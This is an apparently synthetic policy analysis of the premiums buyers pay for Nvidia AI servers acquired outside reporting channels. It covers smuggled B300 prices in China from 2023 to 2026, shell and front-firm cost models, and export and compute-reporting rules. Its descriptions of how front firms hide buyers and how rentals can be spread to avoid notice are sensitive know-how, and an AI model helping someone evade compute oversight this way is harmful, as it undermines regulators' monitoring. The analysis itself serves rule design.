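# Price premiums for acquiring AI accelerators and cloud capacity outside reporting channels

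## What counts as buying AI compute outside reporting channels?

AI accelerators are chips for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The US company Nvidia sells most of them. Its H100 came out in 2022, and its B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, a later and faster generation. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, working together for weeks or months. Hardware on that scale is easier to count than software, so governments have based rules on it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, and the European Union and some US states require developers to disclose information about very large training runs.

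Some buyers still obtain chips, or rent time on them, without the relevant authority knowing, and they may pay more than buyers who purchase openly. The size of this premium matters to anyone who designs or assesses reporting rules, because a rule that triples the cost of a hidden training run will stop many developers who would pay a 10% surcharge.

### Servers and units

Developers usually buy accelerators in servers rather than singly. A typical server contains eight accelerators, ordinary processors, memory, networking equipment and fast links that let the eight chips work on one model. Dealers quote most prices for the whole server. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, which makes prices a little harder to compare.

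Chips of different generations can be compared in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. On that basis, 400 A100s, the model before the H100, equal 126 H100s, or about 0.3 each. A batch of 50,000 chips, 80% of them B200s, equals about 111,000 H100s. If the remaining chips count as one each, a B200 is worth roughly 2.5 H100s. A B200 server at twice the price of an H100 server is therefore cheaper per unit of computing capacity, so a price per chip means little without the model's name. The measure compares peak speeds and leaves out memory and how much of the peak a real training run achieves.

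US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. Dividing a TPP total by 15,800 gives a rough count of H100-equivalents.

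The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, set a limit of 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips below that limit can get case-by-case review for sale to China if they also meet a limit on memory bandwidth. The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, falls under the TPP limit, while the B200 is far over it.

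### What an open buyer pays

A large developer can negotiate directly with Nvidia, though the finished machine usually comes from a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell. Smaller customers go through distributors. Many developers own few chips and instead rent capacity from the big cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) or from neoclouds, younger companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Cloud contracts range from hourly rental to multi-year reservations of thousands of chips.

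Large customers who buy openly tend to get better terms on all these routes. A seller that knows a customer will take thousands of servers over two years can plan production, borrow against the contract and spend less on finding other customers, so it will accept a lower margin. A cloud provider charges less per hour for a long reservation because it no longer carries the risk of idle machines.

Priority can matter as much as price when chips are scarce. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now wants each neocloud's customer list, with every customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published such a requirement. If the report is right, a neocloud with an undisclosed customer risks losing its place in the queue, in addition to any premium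 it pays.

The baseline price is what an open buyer pays for the same hardware or rental on the same date. The price ratio is the price paid outside reporting channels divided by the baseline price, and the premium is that ratio minus one, as a percentage. In a made-up example, a server costs $300,000 on the open market and a buyer outside reporting channels pays $450,000, so the ratio is 1.5 and the premium is 50%.

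The choice of baseline can change the premium considerably. If large open buyers get 10% off, they pay $270,000, and measured against that price, the same hidden purchase has a ratio of 1.67 and a premium of 67%. Even without a smuggler, a hidden buyer who pays list price pays 11% more than the large open buyer. Press reports usually give the ratio, which is easy to mistake for the premium, so "three times the price" means a premium of 200%.

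### Reporting channels in late 2026

A reporting channel is any route by which a purchase, a rental or a training run becomes known to an authority. The main ones differ in what they reveal:

| Channel | The chip | The customer | The training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export license | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud provider's customer check | No | Yes, to the provider | Rarely |
| EU AI Act notification | No | The developer | Yes |
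| California's frontier AI law | No | The developer | Partly, mostly at release |
| Nvidia's location tool (announced) | Yes | The operator | No |

To get an **export license**, the seller applies to BIS before shipping and identifies the chips, the recipient and the declared use. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that sellers need a license to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023.

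Since November 19, 2026, sellers have also needed licenses to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement addresses the risk of diversion, meaning shipment to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Qualifying US-headquartered buyers are exempt in those countries, but the exporter must report the transaction.

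The January rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) sets out the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and safeguards on customer identity and remote access. Few chips seem to reach China by this route at present. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. A sale inside the United States to a US company needs no export license, so licensing provides no information about it.

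**Customer checks by cloud providers.** Providers screen customers against sanctions lists and verify who is paying. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would also have required US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. The firmest duty now comes from export law. The November rule on remote access requires data centers to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including ownership by persons in countries under a US arms embargo, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Providers keep what they learn from these checks to themselves unless they need a license or an investigator asks.

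**Training-compute notifications.** The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers of such models dates from August 2026. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed would reach the threshold in about a month. The Act covers models placed on the EU market, so it generally doesn't cover a model trained elsewhere and never offered there.

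California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times higher. It does not require developers to announce a training run. Developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting of runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

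Tracking the chips themselves is the newest and least settled idea. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling and diversion. The company gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such methods locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not the Malaysian state of Johor from neighboring Singapore.

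Congress may make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), and Faisal lists this Act among them. It is not yet law. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

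No channel in the table connects all three columns. A company can notify the Commission of a training run without saying where its chips came from, and BIS can license a server without learning what anyone trains on it. Because a purchase can be fully disclosed to BIS but unknown to the Commission, calling it "unreported" is only clear if we specify what was not reported and to whom.

### Three unreported channels

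**Smuggled hardware** means accelerators exported in breach of US law. It is the largest part of the gray market (the trade in accelerators outside the maker's authorized sales) and by far the best documented of the three channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly 300,000 of these come from indictments and press investigations, many of them still unproven allegations. Epoch AI infers the rest by estimating how much smuggling escapes notice. Its median guess is that 82% of the smuggled chips pass through brokers and vendors. Reporters have been able to collect prices because brokers have to quote them to strangers.

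**Purchases through shell companies or front firms** hide the real buyer. A shell company has little or no business of its own. A front firm runs a real business, such as a data center, but also buys for a customer it does not disclose. These purchases need not involve a prohibited export. A developer could use a front firm to hide a lawful domestic purchase from a regulator or a competitor.

**Rentals spread across providers** involve no hardware purchase. The developer rents capacity from several clouds, and each provider knows only how much it supplies. Many companies do this openly because one provider has run out of chips or another is cheaper, so the pattern alone is not evidence of concealment. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented capacity outside China.

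Smuggling and hidden buyers overlap in practice. In the largest US case so far, prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that could not have stored or used them all, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. The indictment specifically puts $510 million worth of servers in China. If the allegations hold, the price the final buyers paid already includes the cost of the intermediary company, so adding a separate shell-company premium to the smuggled-server premium would count that cost twice.

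### Banned, reportable and unreported purchases

The law treats purchases in these channels in three quite different ways, and the costs differ accordingly.

Some purchases are banned. A seller who ships B300 servers to China without a license commits an offense under US law, and anyone who knowingly helps also faces legal risk. The buyer has to pay enough to cover that risk and cannot turn to a lawful seller if the price seems too high. But the ban applies to the transaction, not the chip itself. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a server that left the United States unlawfully can be resold openly in Shenzhen.

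Other purchases are lawful but someone must report them. When a US company has accelerators shipped to its own data center in Malaysia, it may qualify for the exemption from licensing, but the exporter must still report to BIS. A developer that trains a model above 10^25 operations for the EU market may buy or rent as many chips as it likes, but it must notify the Commission. In these cases, the only offense is concealment. The seller may have done nothing wrong and may not know there is anything to hide, so it has much less reason to charge extra.

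A third group of purchases is both lawful and unreported. Until November 2026, this included a good deal of offshore renting by Chinese companies. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The group also includes a US company's purchase of 500 servers for a site in Texas, if the company keeps its training runs under the EU and California thresholds. That company has hidden nothing, and it pays a baseline price.

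## How much more do smuggled AI servers cost?

In late 2025, a smuggled B300 server cost perhaps 15% more in China than one bought openly in the United States. A year later, dealers in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the US price. Both numbers are rough, and the recent ones come mostly from offers rather than sales, but the rise is far too large for bad data to explain.

### Prices from 2023 to December 2026

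The earliest usable price dates from June 2023, less than a year after the US barred Nvidia from exporting the A100 and H100 to China. Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023), in *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, spoke with ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China for Reuters. Two of them, in Shenzhen, asked $20,000 for a single A100, double the usual price. A Hong Kong startup that wanted two to four A100s received quotes of HK$150,000 ($19,150) each, without warranty or support. The premium for someone buying a few chips was therefore 90% to 100%.

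An analyst told the reporters that such premiums could collapse once the startups behind the demand dropped out. A similar drop may have happened in 2024, when supply was easier, though the evidence is a rental price rather than a purchase price. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times finding that Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the US. They seem unlikely to have charged so little if the hardware had still cost them double.

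By July 2025 the B200 was the chip in demand, and the Financial Times found servers with eight of them selling for 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000). Lee and Li, in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, put this at 50% above standard pricing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* gives the same figure and specifies that the comparison is with US prices. A buyer in the US would then have paid about $280,000 to $330,000.

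The B300 began shipping in September 2025, and most later reports give its price. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, reported for Reuters that the price of a B300 server in China rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million in April 2026. The US price also rose, from around $500,000 to about $550,000. The premium over the US price therefore grew from about 15% to 86%.

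When the Financial Times spoke to the traders again in June, several put the price of a B300 server at more than 8 million yuan, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. Prices for old hardware had risen even faster. Servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, had gone from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which cites the same Financial Times article. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, had gone from roughly 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000.

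Prices rose most steeply in the second half of 2026. *倒卖B300*, an October report on would-be server dealers by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), is the best account of the rise. According to several people in the trade, a B300 server available immediately in Shenzhen cost 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April and over 15 million in September. By October 10 the asking price had passed 17 million.

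*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a headline figure of $2.8 million in November. Later that month, after the new US rule on remote access, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gave a top price of $3.4 million. In early December the South China Morning Post reported a price of $3 million, which *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relayed in Taiwan. The last two prices are roughly 20 to 23 million yuan at the exchange rate behind the Caijing figures, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

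| Date | Hardware | Price in China | Baseline price | Ratio | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100, one chip | HK$150,000 ($19,150) | about $10,000 | 1.9 | 92% | Ye and colleagues |
| July 2025 | B200 server | 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000) | $280,000–330,000, implied | 1.5 | 50% | Lee and Li |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan ($575,000) | $500,000 | 1.15 | 15% | Pan and colleagues |
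| Late 2025 | A100 server | 200,000 yuan ($29,000) | none given | – | – | Tom's Hardware |
| January 2026 | H200 server | 2.3 million yuan ($330,000) | 1.5 million yuan, official price in China | 1.5 | 53% | Lahiri |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | $550,000 | 1.9 | 86% | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | B300 server | over 8 million yuan ($1.17 million) | $400,000 | 2.9 | 193% | OODA Loop |
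| June 2026 | A100 server | up to 600,000 yuan ($88,000) | none given | – | – | Tom's Hardware |
| Early August 2026 | B300 server, delivery in 8–12 weeks | $1.35 million | $550,000 | 2.5 | 145% | 财经杂志 |
| September 8, 2026 | B300 server, delivery in 4–8 weeks | 10.3 million yuan with tax ($1.54 million) | $550,000 | 2.8 | 179% | 财经杂志 |
| September 2026 | B300 server, immediate | over 15 million yuan ($2.24 million) | $550,000 | 4.1 | 306% | 财经杂志 |
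| October 10, 2026 | B300 server, immediate | over 17 million yuan ($2.53 million) | $550,000 | 4.6 | 361% | 财经杂志 |
| November 9, 2026 | B300 server | $2.8 million | $550,000, assumed | 5.1 | 409% | Downing |
| November 26, 2026 | B300 server | up to $3.4 million | $550,000, assumed | 6.2 | 518% | Ferreira |
| December 3, 2026 | B300 server | $3 million | $550,000, assumed | 5.5 | 445% | 方 |

The dollar conversions use the exchange rates that the reports give or imply, with the January rate for late 2025 and the April rate for June. The premiums are calculated directly from these inputs and are much less exact than they look. *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* (Lahiri, 2026) is the source of the January figure, which uses a different kind of baseline from all the others.

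### How much the baseline matters

Between April and June 2026 the price of a B300 server in China rose by about 14%, from 7 million yuan to 8 million. Over the same two months the premium in the table more than doubles, from 86% to 193%. Most of that jump comes from the choice of US price. Reuters compared the Chinese price with $550,000, and the Financial Times compared it with $400,000. Applying each US price to both months gives a steadier picture:

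| Price in China | Premium over $550,000 | Premium over $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026: 7 million yuan | 86% | 156% |
| June 2026: 8 million yuan | 113% | 193% |

Measured against a constant baseline, the premium rose by 27 or 37 percentage points, whereas switching baselines within a single month changes it by 70 or 80 points. The price rose by a seventh in eight weeks, but a reader who treated the two newspapers' figures as a time series would conclude that the gray market had tightened dramatically.

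It is unclear which US price is right. The Financial Times figure is a typical retail price for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand version of the machine. Pan and colleagues got theirs from two people in the industry and don't name a manufacturer. 财经杂志 also gives about $550,000, but describes it as the ex-factory price. An ex-factory price can hardly be almost 40% above the retail price of the same machine, so either the configurations differ or one of the figures is out of date. Timing could explain some of the gap, since memory became scarce and expensive during 2026 and a B300 server contains a lot of it.

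For spring and summer 2026, $550,000 looks like the better baseline. It comes from people who were tracking the price at the time, and it fits the reported rise from $500,000. Reuters and Caijing both give this figure, which is some support, though Caijing may have repeated it from Reuters.

The premium in the autumn is harder to estimate because US prices quoted for a B300 server in 2026 run as high as $1.2 million, more than double the Reuters figure. Such a quote may be for a larger configuration, or for a small buyer who needed the server immediately when Nvidia's large customers had taken most of the supply. The $3 million asked in December is 2.5 times a US price of $1.2 million, 5.5 times $550,000, and 7.5 times $400,000, so the premium could be as low as 150% or as high as 650%, depending on which US price is used. Ferreira puts the markup at five to six times US prices, which implies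 a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000 if the multiple applies to the top offer of $3.4 million. That seems a reasonable range for the end of the year, somewhat above the April price but far less than double it.

In January 2026 resellers quoted about 2.3 million yuan for a black-market server with eight H200s, which Lahiri reports as a 50% premium. The baseline seems to be Nvidia's price for chips bound for China, about $27,000 each, or close to 1.5 million yuan for eight. Few buyers could get that price, because Chinese customs officials were holding the chips at the border. The two prices may also cover different goods, since the 1.5 million yuan is for an "eight-chip module" and a complete server also needs processors, memory and networking equipment. If the baseline leaves those out, the true premium was below 50%. The premium over what an American company paid for an H200 server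 that month may also have been quite different.

**The A100 figures** have no open-market baseline, since an open buyer in 2026 would normally buy something newer, but they can be compared with the B300 figures per unit of computing capacity. Eight A100s supply about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so at 600,000 yuan for the server, each H100-equivalent cost around $35,000. If a B300 counts for about as much as a B200, a B300 server supplies around 20 H100-equivalents, which cost about $59,000 each on the gray market in June and about $28,000 each when bought openly in the US.

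A Chinese buyer willing to use six-year-old chips paid roughly 25% more per unit of peak speed than an American buyer paid for new ones, while a Chinese buyer who insisted on B300s paid more than double the American price. The old chips have less memory and use more electricity for the same work, so their savings over B300s were smaller per unit of usable computing. Even so, the premium for the newest server overstates what a flexible buyer had to pay. A100s also cost less per chip in June 2026, at about $11,000, than in June 2023, even though their price had tripled in six months.

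### Offers and completed sales

Most prices in the table are quotes that traders gave to reporters or other traders, and may not be what anyone paid. 财经杂志 followed a middleman who flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 after hearing that the city held 1,000 B300 servers ready for sale. One evening he waited outside a hotel where a seller was supposedly staying. He counted forty or fifty people there, and everyone he asked was also a middleman. The closest he came to a deal was with a seller who had one server and would sell it only if the buyer also committed to buying eight more for later delivery. After almost two months, he had closed no sales.

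He had trouble with buyers as well. One sent him fake images of large bank transfers, and another stopped replying when he asked for proof of funds. In a market like this, quoted prices can rise without anyone paying them, because a dealer with no stock loses nothing by quoting high and several middlemen may be offering the same machine. The December price of $3 million is also weak evidence of what a B300 server would sell for, since dealers may not have had any to sell. According to 方, a Shenzhen reseller said that B300 servers had long been out of stock and that customers were having to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s.

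Asking prices are therefore probably higher than what buyers pay, though it is unclear by how much. The gap between prices for immediate and later delivery provides a clue. In early September, a B300 server for immediate delivery was quoted at over 15 million yuan. That month, 财经杂志 saw a purchase contract for one at 10.3 million yuan, including tax, with delivery in batches over four to eight weeks. The contract is the only document supporting any price from the second half of 2026, and its price is about a third lower than the spoken quotes.

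Buyers who agreed to wait got a discount but risked the seller reselling their servers. The contract set a penalty of 5% of its value for late delivery. If the seller resold the servers, it owed the buyer a full refund plus 30% of the contract's value. At September prices, a seller who did this would have paid a penalty of about 3.1 million yuan and received at least 4.7 million yuan more from the new customer than from the original one. One middleman told the magazine that servers for immediate sale came from such defaults. A buyer who signed at 10.3 million yuan might get a server at a ratio of 2.8, or might get a refund and compensation and then face a price of 15 million. Courts are also unlikely to help much in enforcing a contract for smuggled goods. The contract price is therefore a reasonable lower bound for September, and the price for immediate delivery is a reasonable upper bound.

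Evidence from the calmer market of 2025 is better. The Financial Times based its July article on sales contracts, company filings and people directly involved in the deals, according to Tom's Hardware. One distributor had reportedly sold several hundred B200 systems for almost $400 million in total. At $420,000 to $490,000 each, that would be about 800 to 950 servers, which is consistent with "several hundred". This check is weak because someone may have calculated the total from the unit price, but hundreds of deliveries make it much more likely that buyers paid close to the quoted price.

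The 2023 report also includes a completed purchase of four A100s from local vendors by a department at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, but it does not give the price. The $19,150 figure often quoted from that report is a vendor's offer to a startup that was still negotiating.

Public procurement records might eventually provide firmer prices. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* describes a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, which showed H200s reaching Chinese buyers through the gray market before any legal sale. Tenders usually include a budget or a winning bid, so a researcher could collect prices that organizations had committed to paying. These prices would still cover mostly universities and state bodies, not the large private companies that train the most capable models.

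These prices all leave out some of a gray-market buyer's costs. Nvidia says it provides no service, support or repairs for diverted systems, whereas someone buying openly usually gets a warranty with the server. Vendors in Ye and colleagues' study warned that refurbished chips passed off as A100s had become common. Some buyers lose their entire payment. One middleman described a deal for memory chips worth over 8 million yuan in which an intermediary disappeared with the money. The rate of such losses is unknown, but if one order in ten ended that way, the servers that did arrive would cost an average of 11% more than the agreed price.

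### How many sources there really are

Dozens of articles give gray-market prices, but few newsrooms did the underlying reporting. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China* republishes the April Reuters report. OODA Loop and Tom's Hardware both draw on the Financial Times' June interviews, and Lee and Li draw on its July 2025 investigation. The original evidence for the B300 consists of four anonymous sources cited by Reuters, several traders cited by the Financial Times, several people in the trade cited by Caijing, and what the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post heard in Shenzhen in the last weeks of November.

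These reports agree fairly well where they overlap. Reuters and the Financial Times both put the price at about 4 million yuan in late 2025. For April 2026, Reuters reports about 7 million and Caijing 5.5 to 7 million. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the sources were independent, but traders in one city hear the same rumors, and reporters may well have talked to some of the same people.

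Caijing's price range for April also shows how uncertain any single quote is. Against a baseline of $550,000, the low end of 5.5 million yuan is a 46% premium and the high end of 7 million yuan is an 86% premium. That spread of 40 percentage points, within one city in one month, is larger than the rise from April to June when both months are measured against the same baseline.

### Configurations, taxes and exchange rates

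"B300 server" is a loose description. The September contract specifies a "B300 (3T)", presumably one with three terabytes of memory, but most reports specify only that the server has eight chips. Memory was so expensive in 2026 that two servers with the same accelerators could differ considerably in price. Some reports also call an eight-chip server a "rack", as Lee and Li do for the B200. Downing's headline gives a price of $2.8 million for a B300 "rack". That would be a discount for Nvidia's 72-chip rack, since 72 chips would cost nearly $5 million at the US server price. Only an eight-chip server fits the October and late November prices.

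Including tax in the price can change the premium by tens of percentage points. China charges 13% value-added tax on ordinary imports from Hong Kong, and the parties to a deal for AMD servers that Caijing followed argued over who would pay it. Traders sometimes include the tax in their quotes and sometimes don't, while the US price probably excludes sales tax. Removing the 13% tax lowers the September contract price from 10.3 million yuan to about 9.1 million, and the premium from 179% to 147%.

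The tax may account for a price rise that 财经杂志 reports. In early August, a company that buys servers for Chinese clients quoted $1.35 million, or about 9.06 million yuan, for delivery in two to three months. By September 8 its price was 10.3 million yuan including tax, which the magazine describes as an increase of a million yuan in a month. The magazine does not specify whether the August quote included tax. If it didn't, adding 13% brings it to 10.24 million yuan, which means the price for later delivery barely changed. That would be hard to reconcile with claims that prices were rising sharply every week, though those claims may have been about servers for immediate delivery.

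Exchange rates matter less, but they cause mistakes in reported prices. The yuan strengthened from about 7.1 to the dollar in July 2025 to about 6.7 in the autumn of 2026, so an unchanged price in yuan would have risen 6% in dollars. At the April rate, 600,000 yuan is $88,000, but Tom's Hardware converts it to $82,000 in one paragraph and $67,000 in the next. The 8 million yuan reported in June is $1.17 million at the same rate, not the $1.1 million in most headlines. With a baseline of $400,000, that difference changes the premium by 18 percentage points.

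### The range that survives

There is decent evidence that smuggled B200 servers sold at a premium of about 50% in mid-2025. For late 2025, the estimated premium on a B300 server is between 15% and 45%, depending on which of the two US prices is used. The lower end is more likely, because Reuters's US price is for those months and its sources gave both the smuggled price and the US price.

In the spring and early summer of 2026, buyers of smuggled B300 servers paid roughly 1.5 to 3 times the US price. Most of the evidence fits a ratio close to 2. Ratios near 3 depend on using $400,000 as the US price, and ratios near 1.5 depend on the lowest quotes in Shenzhen.

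From September, the range widened. Buyers who accepted later delivery and a real chance of never receiving the server could sign a contract at about 2.5 to 3 times the US price. Dealers who said they had a server in hand asked for about 4 times the US price in September and 4.5 to 6 times by the end of November, based on a US price of $550,000 to $680,000. A reasonable single estimate for a server actually delivered in late 2026 is 4 times the US price, a premium of 300%, though 3 and 5 times are both easy to defend. The lowest ratio from late-November prices is 2.5, based on $3 million in Shenzhen and $1.2 million in the US.

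These prices may not last. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the remote-access rule took effect on November 19. The chips were meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. If buyers on the open market take them, the baseline price could fall, raising the premium even if prices in Shenzhen stay the same. If a good share ends up in China instead, asking prices there will fall from their November level.

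## What does buying through shell companies and front firms cost?

Hiding a purchase behind another company costs little compared with the price of a smuggled server. The main published estimate of the extra cost is 1.6% to 47% of a chip's price, depending on the chip and the type of company. The same expenses would add less than 10% to the price of a newer chip. Seizures, fines and prison sentences can add more. Court records are of limited help because they usually give the value of the hardware but rarely what the intermediaries earned.

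### The 2023 cost model

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated what a large smuggling operation might cost in 2025. They guessed that far fewer restricted chips, only hundreds, would reach China in 2023.

They modeled two arrangements. In the first, many shell companies in several countries place small orders with distributors, about 100 chips a year each. In the second, about two front firms run small cloud businesses and buy in bulk, about 8,000 chips a year each. Each front firm sends 80% of its chips to China and keeps the rest in its own data center. The appendix to their report lists the expenses:

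| | Shell companies, small orders | Front cloud firms, bulk orders |
|---|---|---|
| Staff outside China | 1–4 people per country | 5–40 employees and 1–6 liaison staff per firm |
| Coordinators in China | 2–10 people | 2–15 people |
| Average salary | $32,000 | $26,000 for the firm's employees, $32,000 for the others |
| Data center space and hardware other than AI chips | none | $940,000 per firm per year |
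| Offices, legal and administrative costs | $76,000 per country per year | $130,000 per firm per year |
| Shipping | $0.20 per chip | $0.50 per chip |
| Added cost per chip (95% interval) | $4,700 ($93 to $410,000) | $580 ($60 to $10,000) |
| Premium on a $10,000 A100 | 47% (0.9% to 3,900%) | 5.7% (0.6% to 100%) |
| Premium on a $35,000 H100 | 14% (0.3% to 1,100%) | 1.6% (0.2% to 30%) |

A front firm costs about $2.4 million a year to run, but it handles so many chips that its cost per chip is an eighth of the shell companies'.

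The premium is a lower percentage on the H100 because offices and salaries cost the same whichever chip the company buys. An overhead of $4,700 per chip is 47% of the price of a $10,000 chip but only about 14% of a $35,000 one. The percentage has kept falling as chips have become more expensive. A server with eight B300s costs $550,000, or about $69,000 per chip including the rest of the machine. An overhead of $4,700 would add 7% to that, and $580 would add less than 1%. Salaries and rents have probably risen since 2023, but they would have to rise about sevenfold to bring the premium back to 47%.

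The intervals are so wide that the model barely constrains the cost of using shell companies. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about volume. Grunewald and Aird's central estimate is that the shell companies would deliver 1,500 chips a year, with an interval from 10 to 190,000. At the low end, the cost of staff and offices in several countries is spread over only ten chips, so the cost per chip is very high. Grunewald and Aird describe their cost assumptions as "based mostly on our intuitions" and spent much less time on them than on the quantities.

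The central estimate for shell companies is also hard to reproduce from the listed inputs. With two or three people in each of the report's ten countries, six coordinators, and the central figures for salaries and offices, the operation costs about $1.75 million a year, or about $1,200 per chip for 1,500 chips. That is a quarter of the published $4,700, and would put the premium at 12% on an A100 and 3% on an H100. The difference may arise because the published figure comes from a simulation over the full ranges, some of them very skewed, but the 47% premium is a weak basis for policy either way.

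All these figures assume that the smugglers only break even. Grunewald and Aird think this is likely if the Chinese state runs the operation, but unlikely if it merely sponsors or endorses one. Independent brokers charge what buyers will pay. In 2023, a smuggled A100 sold for about 90% above its usual price, roughly twice the premium in the shell company model and 16 times that in the front firm model. The break-even figures are more relevant to a developer that sets up its own front firm, since it doesn't have to pay for a broker's profit.

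### What the cases show about money

Investigations since 2024 involve much larger sums than the model anticipated. Few of them have produced convictions.

In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme. That money covered hardware as well as any profit, so the commission rate can't be calculated from it. Prosecutors also charged two other men in connection with the scheme, and those charges were still allegations when the department announced them.

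The other plea came in the Supermicro case, where Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate US export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sun's plea doesn't establish anyone else's guilt. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment in March 2026.

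**The Supermicro allegations.** A company in Southeast Asia allegedly made $2.5 billion worth of purchases in 2024 and 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives no commission, fee or markup for anyone involved, but it does allow a rough test of the front firm model at a much larger scale.

The number of chips depends on the price per server. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese appliance company that ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each for $120 million, or $400,000 per server, through a Malaysian shell company that a broker had helped it set up. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips. If the Southeast Asian company cost as much to run as one of the model's front firms, $2.4 million a year, its overhead over two years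 was about $100 per chip, or 0.2% of the price.

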